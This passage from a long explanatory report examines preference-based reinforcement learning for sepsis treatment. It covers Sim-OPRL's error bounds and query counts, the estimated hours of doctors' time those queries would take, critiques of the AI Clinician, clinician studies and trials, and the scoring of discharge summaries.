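Simulation did not help with the unknown state because the transition models had no data on how to reach it, so the pessimistic policy avoided it. A method with live access to the star also needed about 4 queries to reach the target, but it ended with a higher score because it could try reaching the unknown state.

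The hospital in the previous section, where every patient received exactly one more litre of fluid before norepinephrine, has the same problem as the unknown state. An expert there should see a course of treatment that begins with norepinephrine instead of the extra litre, but no patient was treated that way, so Sim-OPRL has no sound way to predict the result. It could simulate that course only if some patients had received norepinephrine early for another reason, such as a weak heart that ruled out the extra litre. Even then, the prediction would hold mainly for patients with weak hearts.

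### What the error bound gains

For Sim-OPRL, Pace and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ H · R_max · C_T · √(c_T · L_T / N_o) + 2 · κ · √(c_R · L_R / N_p).

The symbols have the same meaning as in the bound for recorded comparisons. The first term, for errors in predicting what happens next, is unchanged. The second no longer includes the factor α or the reward coverage factor C_R.

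C_R was needed because the expert judged one kind of trajectory while the program had to estimate the value of another. With simulated rollouts, the two kinds are the same. With high probability, the candidates include the best policy that the records allow. The program shows the expert rollouts from the two candidates on which the reward models differ most, so the uncertainty about the best policy is no greater than the uncertainty about the pairs shown. Each answer reduces that uncertainty, regardless of what the staff in the records did.

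The proof covers an idealised version of the method, which considers every plausible reward function and finds the exact best policy for each. The program used in the experiments had five reward models, and on the sepsis task it only approximated the best policy for each. If all five are wrong in the same way, the candidates may not include the best policy, and the program may then never generate a query about it.

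The bound also shows how the number of queries depends on the quality of the transition model. If ε is the shortfall that a user will accept and ε_T is the part that would remain even if the program knew the true reward, the number of queries grows in proportion to

1/(ε − ε_T)².

As with recorded pairs, when the target is 20 points, a model error of 15 instead of 10 quadruples the number of queries, and an error of 18 multiplies it by 25. If the error reaches 20, the bound gives no guarantee, however many answers are collected, although Pace and colleagues show that a policy can still do well by luck when errors in the two models cancel out.

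A hospital with more records can therefore ask experts fewer questions. Suppose its records leave an error of 15 points. Because of the square root in the first term, four times as many records of the same kind would halve that error to 7.5. The error allowed in the reward would then rise from 5 points to 12.5, and the number of queries would fall by a factor of 6.25. Hospitals that pooled their records might therefore save more expert time than by choosing better questions. In the star, Pace and colleagues found that larger sets of records reduced the number of queries, both for Sim-OPRL and for recorded pairs chosen by disagreement.

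### The simulated patients

The sepsis experiment takes its patients from a simulator that Michael Oberst and David Sontag published in 2019. Researchers often use it to test medical applications of reinforcement learning. It describes a patient by heart rate, systolic blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose and whether the patient has diabetes. Each measurement has a few levels, such as low, normal and high. Together with diabetes status, these levels give 180 combinations, and with the eight combinations of three treatments the simulator has 1,440 states.

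At each of up to 20 steps, a policy sets antibiotics, a vasopressor and mechanical ventilation each to on or off. Antibiotics bring a high heart rate back to normal with probability 0.5, and ventilation restores low oxygen with probability 0.7. In a patient without diabetes, the vasopressor raises low blood pressure to normal with probability 0.7, and normal pressure to high with the same probability. In a patient with diabetes, it raises low pressure to normal with probability 0.5 and to high with probability 0.4, and it can also raise blood glucose by one level. Vital signs that no treatment is affecting occasionally drift up or down.

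A patient dies when three or more vital signs are abnormal. The reward depends only on survival, with −1 for a death and +1 for a survivor. A patient who survives after a long stretch on a ventilator gets the same reward as one who hardly needed it.

This is a small part of what intensive-care staff have to decide. The simulator has no intravenous fluids, so there is no choice between more fluid and norepinephrine, on which the guidelines leave room for judgement. It has no doses either. The state also contains everything that determines what can happen next, whereas real charts leave out much of what doctors see and act on at the bedside.

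Pace and colleagues generated 10,000 recorded episodes, or up to 200,000 patient-steps, with a nearly optimal policy that had a noise level of 0.1. This usually means that the policy chooses the best combination of treatments nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one of the eight combinations at random, so the best combination appears about 91% of the time and each of the others about 1%. Such records are unusually good for learning because they show the best treatment in most of the situations it leads to, along with a few examples of every alternative.

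### How many queries each method needed

The target was again to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The final version of the paper gives much lower counts than an earlier one. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Where the pairs come from | Queries, final version | Queries, earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Records, chosen by disagreement | 642 ± 72 | 2,246 ± 143 |
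| Simulated rollouts (Sim-OPRL) | 225 ± 46 | 830 ± 88 |
| Live interaction with the simulator | 75 ± 11 | 261 ± 59 |

In the earlier version, pairs drawn at random from the records needed 18,856 ± 427 queries.

Every count in the table fell by a factor of about 3.5 between the two versions. Both describe the same simulator, 10,000 episodes, batches of 100 and the same weights for pessimism, so the drop has no obvious explanation. The ratios changed little, with recorded pairs requiring 2.7 times as many queries as simulated rollouts in the earlier version and 2.9 times as many in the final one. The ranking of the methods therefore seems fairly robust, but the figure of 225 is not a reliable basis for planning a study with doctors.

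Part of the gap between the first two rows may also come from how widely the program searched. To save computing time, it compared only 45 candidate pairs for each query about the records, out of about 50 million possible pairs in the 10,000 episodes, and took the one with the greatest disagreement. For Sim-OPRL, it had ten rollouts from each of five policies, which form 1,000 pairs between different policies. A wider search through the records might have found better questions and lowered the figure of 642.

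Sim-OPRL sends out the first 100 of its 225 questions before any answers have come in, when its reward models are still close to random. This did no harm in the star, because there were few routes to compare. With 1,440 states, a small first batch might save queries, though it would add a round.

The figure of 75 for live interaction is smaller than one batch, so it is presumably an interpolation. It also leaves out the largest burden, which is on patients. To choose a question, the live method runs each of its five candidate policies ten times in the real environment. In a hospital, 50 people would receive experimental treatment before an expert compared two of their cases. If the program repeated these runs for every query, 75 queries would involve 3,750 hospital stays. The live method also adds a bonus for treatments with uncertain effects, because it learns the most from trying them,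 whereas Sim-OPRL subtracts a penalty.

Learning from simulated rollouts also took fewer queries than learning from recorded pairs in the other tasks for which Pace and colleagues report counts, but usually by a smaller margin. The figures for the grid, a 4-by-4 board with penalties in one corner, come from the earlier version.

| Task | Recorded pairs, by disagreement | Simulated rollouts | Ratio |
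|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Sepsis simulator | 642 | 225 | 2.9 |
| HalfCheetah, expert runs mixed in | 45 | 30 | 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah, random records | 71 | 50 | 1.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre records | 49 | 36 | 1.4 |
| Grid | 66 | 49 | 1.3 |

Pace and colleagues built the star to show the weakness of recorded pairs, so its ratio is an extreme case. On HalfCheetah, with only 30 queries and records of random movement, the policy scored 49 with simulated rollouts and 47 with recorded pairs. When expert runs were mixed into the records, the scores were 80 and 72. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons.

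Yang and colleagues' later results with OPRIDE also support asking questions about the best policy, but they come from movement, manipulation and navigation tasks, so they do not retest the finding on sepsis.

### What the queries would cost in doctors' time

Each pair consists of two patients with up to 20 steps each, so 225 pairs contain up to 9,000 patient-steps to read, and 642 pairs up to 25,680. At 5 minutes a pair, as assumed in the first section, 225 pairs take about 19 hours and 642 take about 54. The confidence interval for Sim-OPRL is 15 to 23 hours. If three doctors answer each query, the totals are 56 and 161 hours.

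With the counts from the earlier version, one doctor would need 69 hours for the simulated rollouts, 187 hours for recorded pairs chosen by disagreement, and about 1,570 hours (most of a working year) for random pairs.

Five minutes may be enough for the simulator's patients. Each step has eight entries, five for the patient and three for the treatments. A pair has 320 entries, so the doctor would have to read about one per second. A real intensive-care chart has far more entries per hour, including laboratory results, doses and notes.

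Sending doctors 225 queries in batches of 100 takes three rounds, while 642 queries take seven. Retraining between rounds would probably not delay the doctors, since all the paper's experiments together took less than 72 hours of computing, but getting the same doctors back seven times is harder.

These hours are enough to get a policy within 20 points of the best, which is a loose target for medicine. Pace and colleagues do not translate points into deaths. If 0 meant that every patient dies and 100 that every patient survives, a shortfall of 20 points would mean 20 additional deaths per 100 patients. If 100 stood for the best policy's result, there would be somewhat fewer additional deaths, but still more than any hospital would accept.

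A stricter target would require much more reading. If the transition model were perfect, so that only errors in the reward remained, going from 20 points to 5 would take 16 times as many queries (3,600 instead of 225) and 300 hours of reading. If the transition model accounted for 4 of the points, it would take 256 times as many queries and 4,800 hours. These figures extrapolate from an upper bound on the error, and real learning may be faster. Still, most of the reading could go towards removing the last few points of error, which matter most to patients.

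### Ties and known outcomes

A computer stood in for the expert and answered queries using the simulator's true reward, which totals +1 for a patient who survives and −1 for one who dies. When a query compares two survivors, or two patients who died, the totals are equal, so under the Bradley–Terry model either patient's course is equally likely to be preferred.

If 80% of patients survive, both survive in 64% of randomly drawn pairs and both die in 4%, so 68% of the answers give no information about the reward. At a survival rate of 90%, the share is 82%. When one patient survives and the other dies, the totals differ by only 2 points, so the model gives a probability of 0.88 that the expert prefers the survivor. If the computer drew its answers from that model, about one in eight of its answers on these pairs was wrong.

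Ties probably help explain why, in the earlier version, random pairs needed 8.4 times as many queries as pairs chosen by disagreement. At a survival rate of 94%, for example, 89% of random pairs would tie, and a method that always found a pair with different outcomes would need only about a ninth as many queries. Pace and colleagues themselves attribute the large numbers in that version to the sparse reward.

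Sim-OPRL can run into the same difficulty for a different reason. The expert compares patients simulated under policies that may be the best, and most patients survive under good policies. As the candidate policies improve, both patients survive more often, so the expert's answers provide less information. Choosing the pair on which the reward models disagree most may avoid some of these ties, but not when the models wrongly disagree about two survivors.

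Doctors would probably not treat all survivors as equal. They might prefer the patient who spent less time on a ventilator or whose blood pressure did not swing between low and high, so their answers could contain information that the simulated labels lack. But these comparisons are also harder, because people often struggle to state a clear preference between similar segments, as Mu, Hu and colleagues point out in *CLARIFY*. A doctor choosing between two similar recoveries may hesitate, contradict a colleague or decline to answer, so each useful answer would take more of doctors' time. Pace and colleagues also acknowledge that binary comparisons may not fully capture what people want.

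If survival is all that matters, though, nobody needs to ask a doctor, because the records already show who died. A program could label each of the 10,000 recorded patients +1 or −1 and learn the reward from those labels without any queries. It could also apply the death rule (three or more abnormal vital signs) to any simulated patient. Pace and colleagues suggest that in practice a program could start its reward model from related measurements in the records and so need fewer queries, but in their own simulator the recorded outcomes would supply the entire reward.

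The quality of the records raises a similar doubt. The recorded policy usually chose the best treatment, so where records are plentiful, a program could get a nearly optimal policy by copying the most common treatment in each situation, again without any queries. Pace and colleagues compare Sim-OPRL with other ways of choosing questions and with policies that know the true reward. A comparison with this copying policy would also be useful, for the reason Shin and colleagues gave when they trained policies on useless rewards.

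So the experiment measures how efficiently a program can recover a simple rule that somebody already knows. That makes it a fair comparison of methods for choosing questions, since all of them are tested on the same rule. But it provides little evidence about how many answers a program would need to learn a doctor's actual priorities, such as how much time on a ventilator is worth a slightly better chance of survival.

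The computer produced the simulated labels by scoring the states from the transition model, whether or not a patient could have reached them. Errors in the transition model could therefore make a question less relevant without making the answer wrong. With doctors, such errors could also affect the answers. A doctor who sees blood pressure recover for no apparent reason may distrust the rest of the chart or assume a cause that isn't recorded there.

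A harder version of the simulation could address some of these points without involving doctors. If the reward subtracted a little for every step on a ventilator or a vasopressor, two survivors would rarely tie, and the record of deaths would no longer be enough to predict the answer. The simulation could also use records of worse treatment. Pace and colleagues varied the quality of the records in the star and on HalfCheetah, but for sepsis they report counts only for records from a policy close to the best.

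## What intensive-care doctors do when asked to judge sepsis treatment

In Pace and colleagues' sepsis experiment, a computer answered all the queries. Intensive-care doctors have judged sepsis treatment in several other studies. None of these studies had doctors choose which of two courses of treatment went better, so they do not provide a query budget. But researchers did record how long a judgement takes, how much doctors disagree about the same patient, and what clinicians notice when a learned model makes implausible predictions.

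### The AI Clinician

Most of these studies involve either the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, or made-up advice of the same kind. The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor. Komorowski's team trained it by offline reinforcement learning, without any preference queries. According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, the team's 2018 study drew on the records of 96,156 adults with sepsis in two databases. The training used 17,083 patients from one of these, MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from Boston.

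The program divides each stay into up to 20 four-hour blocks. In each block it assigns the patient to one of 750 states, which group patients with similar vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatment. It then chooses one of 25 actions, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The program fits a transition model to the records and works out the policy with the highest expected reward.

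Komorowski's team evaluated the policy only on past records. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the policy recommended. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors had given, and earlier and higher doses of vasopressors.

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) explains why this kind of evaluation can mislead. Doctors may treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and these patients may still die more often than the others. If the data do not fully capture how sick each patient was, treatment then seems to cause death, and never treating anyone looks like a good policy. Earlier analyses of sepsis records had this problem. The methods that researchers used to show the value of learned policies also gave a high value to giving no drugs at all. Estimates are also less reliable where doctors rarely chose the recommended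 doses, because they depend on the few patients who happened to receive those doses.

### Simulated patients beside the hospital record

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code, using 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III. Two of the team, Michael Oberst and David Sontag, had also built the sepsis simulator described in the previous section. This time the team simulated patients with a model fitted to real records. They picked a few suspicious cases, simulated five courses of treatment for each under the learned policy, and compared these with the patient's actual vital signs and full clinical notes.

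They used two rules to pick cases. The first selected states in which the policy recommended a much more aggressive treatment than usual, one that doctors had chosen at most 1% of the time. The second selected patients who did far better in the simulation than in the hospital.

The first rule selected a woman who was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. For patients in her state, doctors most often gave 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). Her notes mentioned signs of fluid in the lungs, and her doctors were using diuretics to remove fluid, so the recommendation would probably have put her at greater risk. In two of the five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the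 vasopressor. Her simulated blood pressure hardly changed at the next step, although the drug takes effect within half an hour.

The second rule selected a man who had collapsed and turned out to have advanced lung cancer. He died after he, his family and his doctors had decided on comfort care. In all five simulated courses, he received low doses of fluid and vasopressor and was alive after 90 days. Two of those courses ended after four hours, while the average intensive-care stay is 3.3 days.

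Two patients prove little, so Ji and colleagues searched the whole dataset for the same faults and found three.

The model discharged patients too early. The records stop after 20 blocks, and the published code adds a transition from the last block to survival or death, although many patients were still in intensive care at that point. Because the model does not track which block a patient is in, it spreads these artificial endings over the whole stay, and even a critically ill patient has some chance of leaving at any moment.

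The policy also favoured high vasopressor doses that doctors had rarely tried. In the bypass patient's state, all six recorded patients who received the recommended treatment survived, as did 148 of the 161 who received the most common treatment. The program ranked the rare treatment higher on this evidence, but if both treatments had the same survival rate of 92%, six patients out of six would survive about 60% of the time. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had followed the policy least often. The usual treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87.

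Finally, in 52.8% of the model's simulated courses that ended in survival and discharge, the patient was still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training records. This may be because the program records the highest dose in each four-hour block, so a patient who stopped the drug early in the last block still counts as receiving it at discharge.

A doctor comparing simulated patients could be shown courses like these. Suppose both patients in a pair go home on a large dose of norepinephrine. The doctor can pick the one with the steadier blood pressure, and the program will update its reward function, but the doctor cannot report that both courses are impossible. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors say they could not compare two clips. Doctors would need a separate answer for an impossible course, and the program would have to use that answer to correct the transition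 model instead of the reward.

Pessimism would catch only some of these errors. Models trained on different samples would probably disagree about a treatment that only six patients had received, and Sim-OPRL would then avoid it. But the early discharges come from the way the code prepares the records, so every model would learn them and there would be no disagreement to penalise.

The clinical notes also mattered because they showed that the man had lung cancer. The model had no variable for it, so nobody could have seen from its predictions alone why his survival was so unlikely. Ji and colleagues add that his doctors may already have been aiming for his comfort while the model was still maximising survival. Preference queries could help a program learn such an aim, but only if the doctor can see the diagnosis, and simulated patients have no notes to show it.

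Ji and colleagues do not report how many clinicians read the cases or how long they took, but close reading of two patients' cases pointed to three faults in a model trained on thousands of patients. A team that plans to ask doctors hundreds of preference queries could first have them read a few simulated courses.

### How far doctors differ on a dose

Members of the AI Clinician team later tested how the system's advice affects prescriptions (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). They recruited 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. Each doctor saw 16 patients on a computer, drawn from a set of 24 in MIMIC-III, and the first four were for practice. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour.

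The doctors worked under four conditions, each with different patients. In one, they saw only the patient's data. In the other three, they also saw either the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with a short explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses.

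Doctors shown the AI Clinician's recommendation chose fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors given no advice, and vasopressor doses that differed by 0.05 µg/kg/min. Both differences were statistically significant. For doctors shown other doctors' doses, the differences were 70 millilitres an hour and 0.04 µg/kg/min, and neither was significant. The averages ignore whether doses were higher or lower, so two groups of doctors given no advice would also differ by more than zero. Only part of the 90 millilitres is therefore an effect of the advice.

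The explanation had no measurable additional effect, and doctors who called it useful did not follow the advice more closely. Doctors' prescriptions varied more when the recommended dose was higher than what they chose unaided, and less when it was lower.

In a follow-up study, the same team measured how much doctors' prescriptions differed. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) had 19 doctors in a simulated intensive-care room prescribe for the same six patients before seeing any advice. On average, a doctor's fluid dose differed from the group's mean for that patient by 217 millilitres an hour, or almost 0.9 litres over four hours, and the vasopressor dose differed by 0.04 µg/kg/min.

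When a program combines several doctors' answers, it can lose information about how strongly each doctor prefers a treatment. Suppose ten doctors compare a course with generous fluid and a course with early norepinephrine, and six prefer the norepinephrine. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether all ten were nearly indifferent or the six and the four both had strong preferences. In the second case, the learned reward represents a mild preference for norepinephrine that none of the doctors holds.

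A majority vote helps less than one might expect. If 60% of all doctors prefer one of two options, a panel of three doctors drawn at random will vote for the other about 35% of the time.

However, doctors can choose different doses without having different preferences, because choosing a dose requires predicting its effects as well as deciding what matters for the patient. Two doctors whose predictions differ may prescribe very differently and still agree on which of two completed courses of treatment went better. Preference queries about whole courses remove much of the guesswork, so doctors may agree more on them than on doses. How consistently clinicians score discharge summaries, which the next section discusses, is a closer guide to how much they would agree on such queries.

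### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

The follow-up study was part of a larger experiment that *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes in full. Thirty-eight doctors each saw six simulated patients with sepsis in a training suite with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. They examined each patient, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, then saw advice on a screen and chose again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

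The researchers wrote the advice themselves but told the doctors that it came from a system that had done well on past records and had not yet been tested on current patients. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses of fluid, vasopressor or both, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. Intensive-care specialists who did not take part in the experiment tested the cases and the advice beforehand and found them credible.

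Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The figure is 92% if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably also have stopped the recommendation. Festor and colleagues point out that milder errors would be harder to spot, so doctors may stop fewer of them. The nurse tried three times to talk each doctor out of one decision about unsafe advice. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted a dose they had first rejected.

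Doctors also stopped about 44 of the 152 safe recommendations (29%), compared with about 63 of the 76 unsafe ones, so roughly two in five stops concerned doses that the researchers considered safe. A program that treated every stop as proof of a bad dose would often be wrong. Some of the doctors may have had good reasons for stopping these doses, though, because nobody knows the best dose for a patient with sepsis.

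Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. They glanced at the screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe, but there was no clear increase in glances at the explanations. They also did not go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. They seem to have judged the dose against their existing picture of the patient. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of the explanations.

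Doctors took an average of 5.4 minutes per case in the simulated ward and about 80 seconds on the computer. If comparing two patients takes twice as long, a preference query would take between 2.7 and 10.8 minutes, a range that includes the 5 minutes assumed earlier. One doctor would then need between 10 and 40 hours to answer the 225 queries that Sim-OPRL needed. But these doctors judged a single moment in a patient's stay, and following two patients through 20 steps would probably take longer.

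Recruitment looks like less of an obstacle than you would expect from the hours required. The 86 doctors in the prescription experiment made 1,376 decisions in sessions of about 45 minutes. At the faster pace, a doctor could answer up to 16 preference queries in a session of that length, so 15 doctors could answer 225 queries, and 43 could provide three answers to each. However, spreading the work this widely mixes differences between doctors into the answers.

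### Four hazards instead of hundreds of comparisons

Doctors can also tell a program directly what to avoid. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), expert clinicians helped define four hazardous decisions and refined them over several rounds. In the table, central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. All pressures are in mm Hg.

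| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | Times the condition occurred | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Highest vasopressor dose, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | 661 | 53.8% |
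| Highest fluid dose, above 240 ml an hour | Mean arterial pressure 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated, central venous pressure 15 or more | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision and retrained the AI Clinician. In the 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III, doctors made one of the four hazardous decisions about 2.2% of the time. The original AI Clinician would have done so 2.0% of the time and the retrained one 1.9%.

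The improvement is small for a penalty aimed at these decisions. One likely reason is that the policy chooses a single action for each of its 750 states, and a state can include patients on both sides of a threshold. A separate rule that blocks the four decisions would avoid this problem, but it would also block them when a doctor had a good reason.

The policies' estimated overall values are hard to believe. They were 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the reward was still +100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 99.5 would mean that about 399 of every 400 patients survive, and a value of 0 would mean that half die. Overly optimistic simulations can produce such estimates, as with the lung cancer patient who survived all five of his simulated courses.

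When a hazard is rare, though, asking doctors to name it is clearly a better use of their time than asking them to compare cases. Doctors withheld fluid in the third situation only 356 times in the records. If a program built each query from two data points drawn at random, only about one query in 1,400 would include such a decision. Once doctors have written the rule down, a computer can apply it to every patient without taking any more of the doctors' time.

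Rules work less well for exceptions, because a fixed threshold leaves out reasons that a doctor can consider when comparing two whole courses of treatment. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the cases covered by the first hazard, and these patients tended to have lower SOFA scores and better laboratory results. The doctors may have decided that these patients could tolerate it. Other untreated patients were probably close to death and no longer receiving full treatment. In the second hazard, some patients with bleeding around the brain may have needed the high pressure.

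A list of hazards also doesn't show how bad each one is. Festor and colleagues chose the 30-point penalty by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the policy, and applied it to all four hazards. With rewards of +100 and −100, losing 30 points equals a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. The doctors defined the hazards, but Festor and colleagues don't report asking them whether an hour of surplus fluid deserves the same penalty as an hour of untreated low blood pressure. A few dozen comparisons might be enough to rank the four hazards by severity. Larger sets of queries could then address harder decisions, such as when to stop giving fluid and start norepinephrine.

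### Prospective trials by late 2026

None of these studies tested whether a learned policy helps real patients. The May 2026 review calls the lack of prospective randomised trials a major barrier to using "AI clinicians". Good results on past records are a weak substitute for such trials. Festor and colleagues' paper on the simulated ward cites a warning system for acute kidney injury that performed well on old data but made outcomes worse when hospitals used it.

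Newer work has used more hospitals but has the same limitation. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide when patients on norepinephrine should also receive vasopressin, a second vasopressor. The study covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals, and the program recommended vasopressin more often than doctors had given it. The European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM) classes the study as retrospective in its summary, also titled *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025).

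*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a randomised trial, VASSPR, in which hospitals alternate between adding vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and waiting until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. The result should help doctors decide whether to start vasopressin early, but the trial does not test a learned policy because both thresholds are fixed.

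In another trial, PRECISE, a machine-learning program identifies infected patients who might do better with a different type of intravenous fluid and prompts the doctor to change the order. It advises only on that choice and does not manage doses from hour to hour. Researchers connected with the trial also surveyed 57 emergency and intensive-care staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, report that 75% would trust AI advice for a stable patient but only 44% would for a critically ill one. Five of the clinicians also talked through a case of septic shock. They saw little use for AI in the first round of fluid, which follows a protocol, but were more open to it for later fluid and the choice of vasopressor. These answers were about imagined situations, and five people are too few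 to generalise from.

The AI Clinician has reached hospital wards only in preliminary studies. In the first, XP1, the program runs on current patients' data in "shadow mode", so the doctors on duty do not see its recommendations. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes four intensive-care units in two NHS trusts, with other intensive-care doctors as evaluators. In May 2026, the registry entry on Syfrah listed one trust as recruiting and the other as not yet recruiting.

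The second study, XP2, would put the recommendations on a bedside computer. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 planned participants, including both doctors and patients, and in February 2026 it still listed the study as not yet enrolling. The study is meant to test whether the system can run in a working unit, in preparation for a large randomised trial.

According to MedPath, doctors in XP2 will say whether each recommended dose is appropriate, too high or too low, whether they will change their own prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the dose. A doctor who answers "too high" prefers a smaller dose in the same situation, so researchers could use these answers to train a reward function. An advantage is that the doctors would be judging doses for real patients rather than simulated ones.

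## Taking preferences from treatment goals and discharge notes

Doctors would need many hours to compare patients pair by pair, but they can sometimes state a rule once instead, as with the four hazards in the previous section. Some researchers have extended this idea by writing down the goal of treatment and using a computer to work out which of two courses of treatment meets it better. Others have used judgements that doctors already made in discharge summaries.

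### Preferences computed from a goal

Xu, Kamra and Liu, in *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried the first approach on a simulated cancer. Each month for six months, a policy chooses one of four doses of chemotherapy. A higher dose shrinks the tumour more but is more toxic. Two policies treat the same simulated patient, and the program labels the better result. Under the simplest goal, survival is better than death. Under a second goal, if the patient survives under both policies, the better result is also the one with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. The program fits a reward function to these labels with the Bradley–Terry model and uses that function to improve both policies.

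Turning a written goal into comparisons, and the comparisons into a reward, means that nobody has to put numbers on the goal's priorities. "Survival first, then few side effects" leaves open how much toxicity a life is worth, while a hand-made reward has to specify it. The same concern motivated preference-based policy iteration, a method from 2012. Its developers tested it on the same cancer model, for which others had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. The developers considered that number arbitrary.

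Xu and colleagues compared the approaches over ten runs each. The table gives averages.

| How the policy chose doses | Survival | Tumour size plus toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant dose | 19.9% | 2.22 |
| Preference-based policy iteration | 21.8% | 2.21 |
| Reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death | 27.0% | 1.16 |
| Best weighted sum of survival and side effects | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| Preferences, survival only | 31.5% | 0.46 |
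| Preferences, survival and then side effects | 31.3% | 0.39 |

Adding side effects to the goal changed little, probably because tumour size and toxicity also determine who dies in this model.

Ties mattered more. As with the survivors in Pace and colleagues' simulator, most pairs ended the same way, and only about 2,000 of 10,000 had a winner. Far fewer patients survived when the program discarded the ties than when it kept them and labelled each one as an even chance, which raised survival above 30%. This labelling works when the two results are equally good. It is riskier when one patient has the smaller tumour and the other the lower toxicity, because the program then treats two results we cannot compare as equally good, which sets a trade-off between tumour size and toxicity that nobody chose.

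Xu and colleagues also tested their method in a simulation of sepsis, where the policy controls when the patient's blood is cleaned in two-hour sessions, but not fluids or vasopressors. The two versions of their method achieved slightly higher survival than a hand-made reward, with 7% and 14.5% fewer sessions.

These experiments involved no doctors or patients, and the labels cost nothing, so the program could use 10,000 in every round of training. But the method requires two policies to treat the same patient, which is possible only in a simulator. Patients in hospital records differ in how ill they were at the start. *medR* (2026) points out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good care. Applying the rule "prefer the survivor" to such a pair would often reward the worse treatment.

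A written goal can also leave out something important. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) used records of 47,144 stays to train two policies that set hourly doses of painkillers and sedatives. One aimed only to reduce pain, and the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Both were associated with less pain. However, patients whose doctors had treated them much as the pain-only policy recommended were slightly more likely to die (a correlation of 0.12), while agreement with the other policy was associated with fewer deaths (−0.32). These are only correlations, but they suggest that leaving survival out of the goal led to worse treatment recommendations.

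### Scoring discharge summaries

A discharge summary describes why a patient came to hospital, what the staff did, how the patient responded and where the patient went afterwards. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses these summaries instead of preference queries, in a method called Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR).

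Tan and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston dataset that Komorowski's team used to train the AI Clinician. They selected 25,370 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, of whom 3,877 (15%) died in hospital. For each stay, they divided the measurements and treatments from 24 hours before the diagnosis to 48 hours after it into four-hour blocks, so a trajectory has at most 18 decisions. Each decision has five possible levels of fluid and five of vasopressor.

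GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, then read each patient's summary and gave the course a score from 1 to 5.

| Score | Course described in the summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a rapid decline that treatment might have changed |
| 2 | Death after a long or largely irreversible illness |
| 3 | Survival with a poor outcome, such as new dependence on dialysis or a move to hospice care |
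| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

The model also gave each summary a relevance score between 0 and 1, depending on how clearly the summary described the treatment of sepsis. In one example, a man with low blood pressure needed norepinephrine only briefly, received two stents for his heart disease and went home. The model gave his course a score of 4 and his summary a relevance of 0.82.

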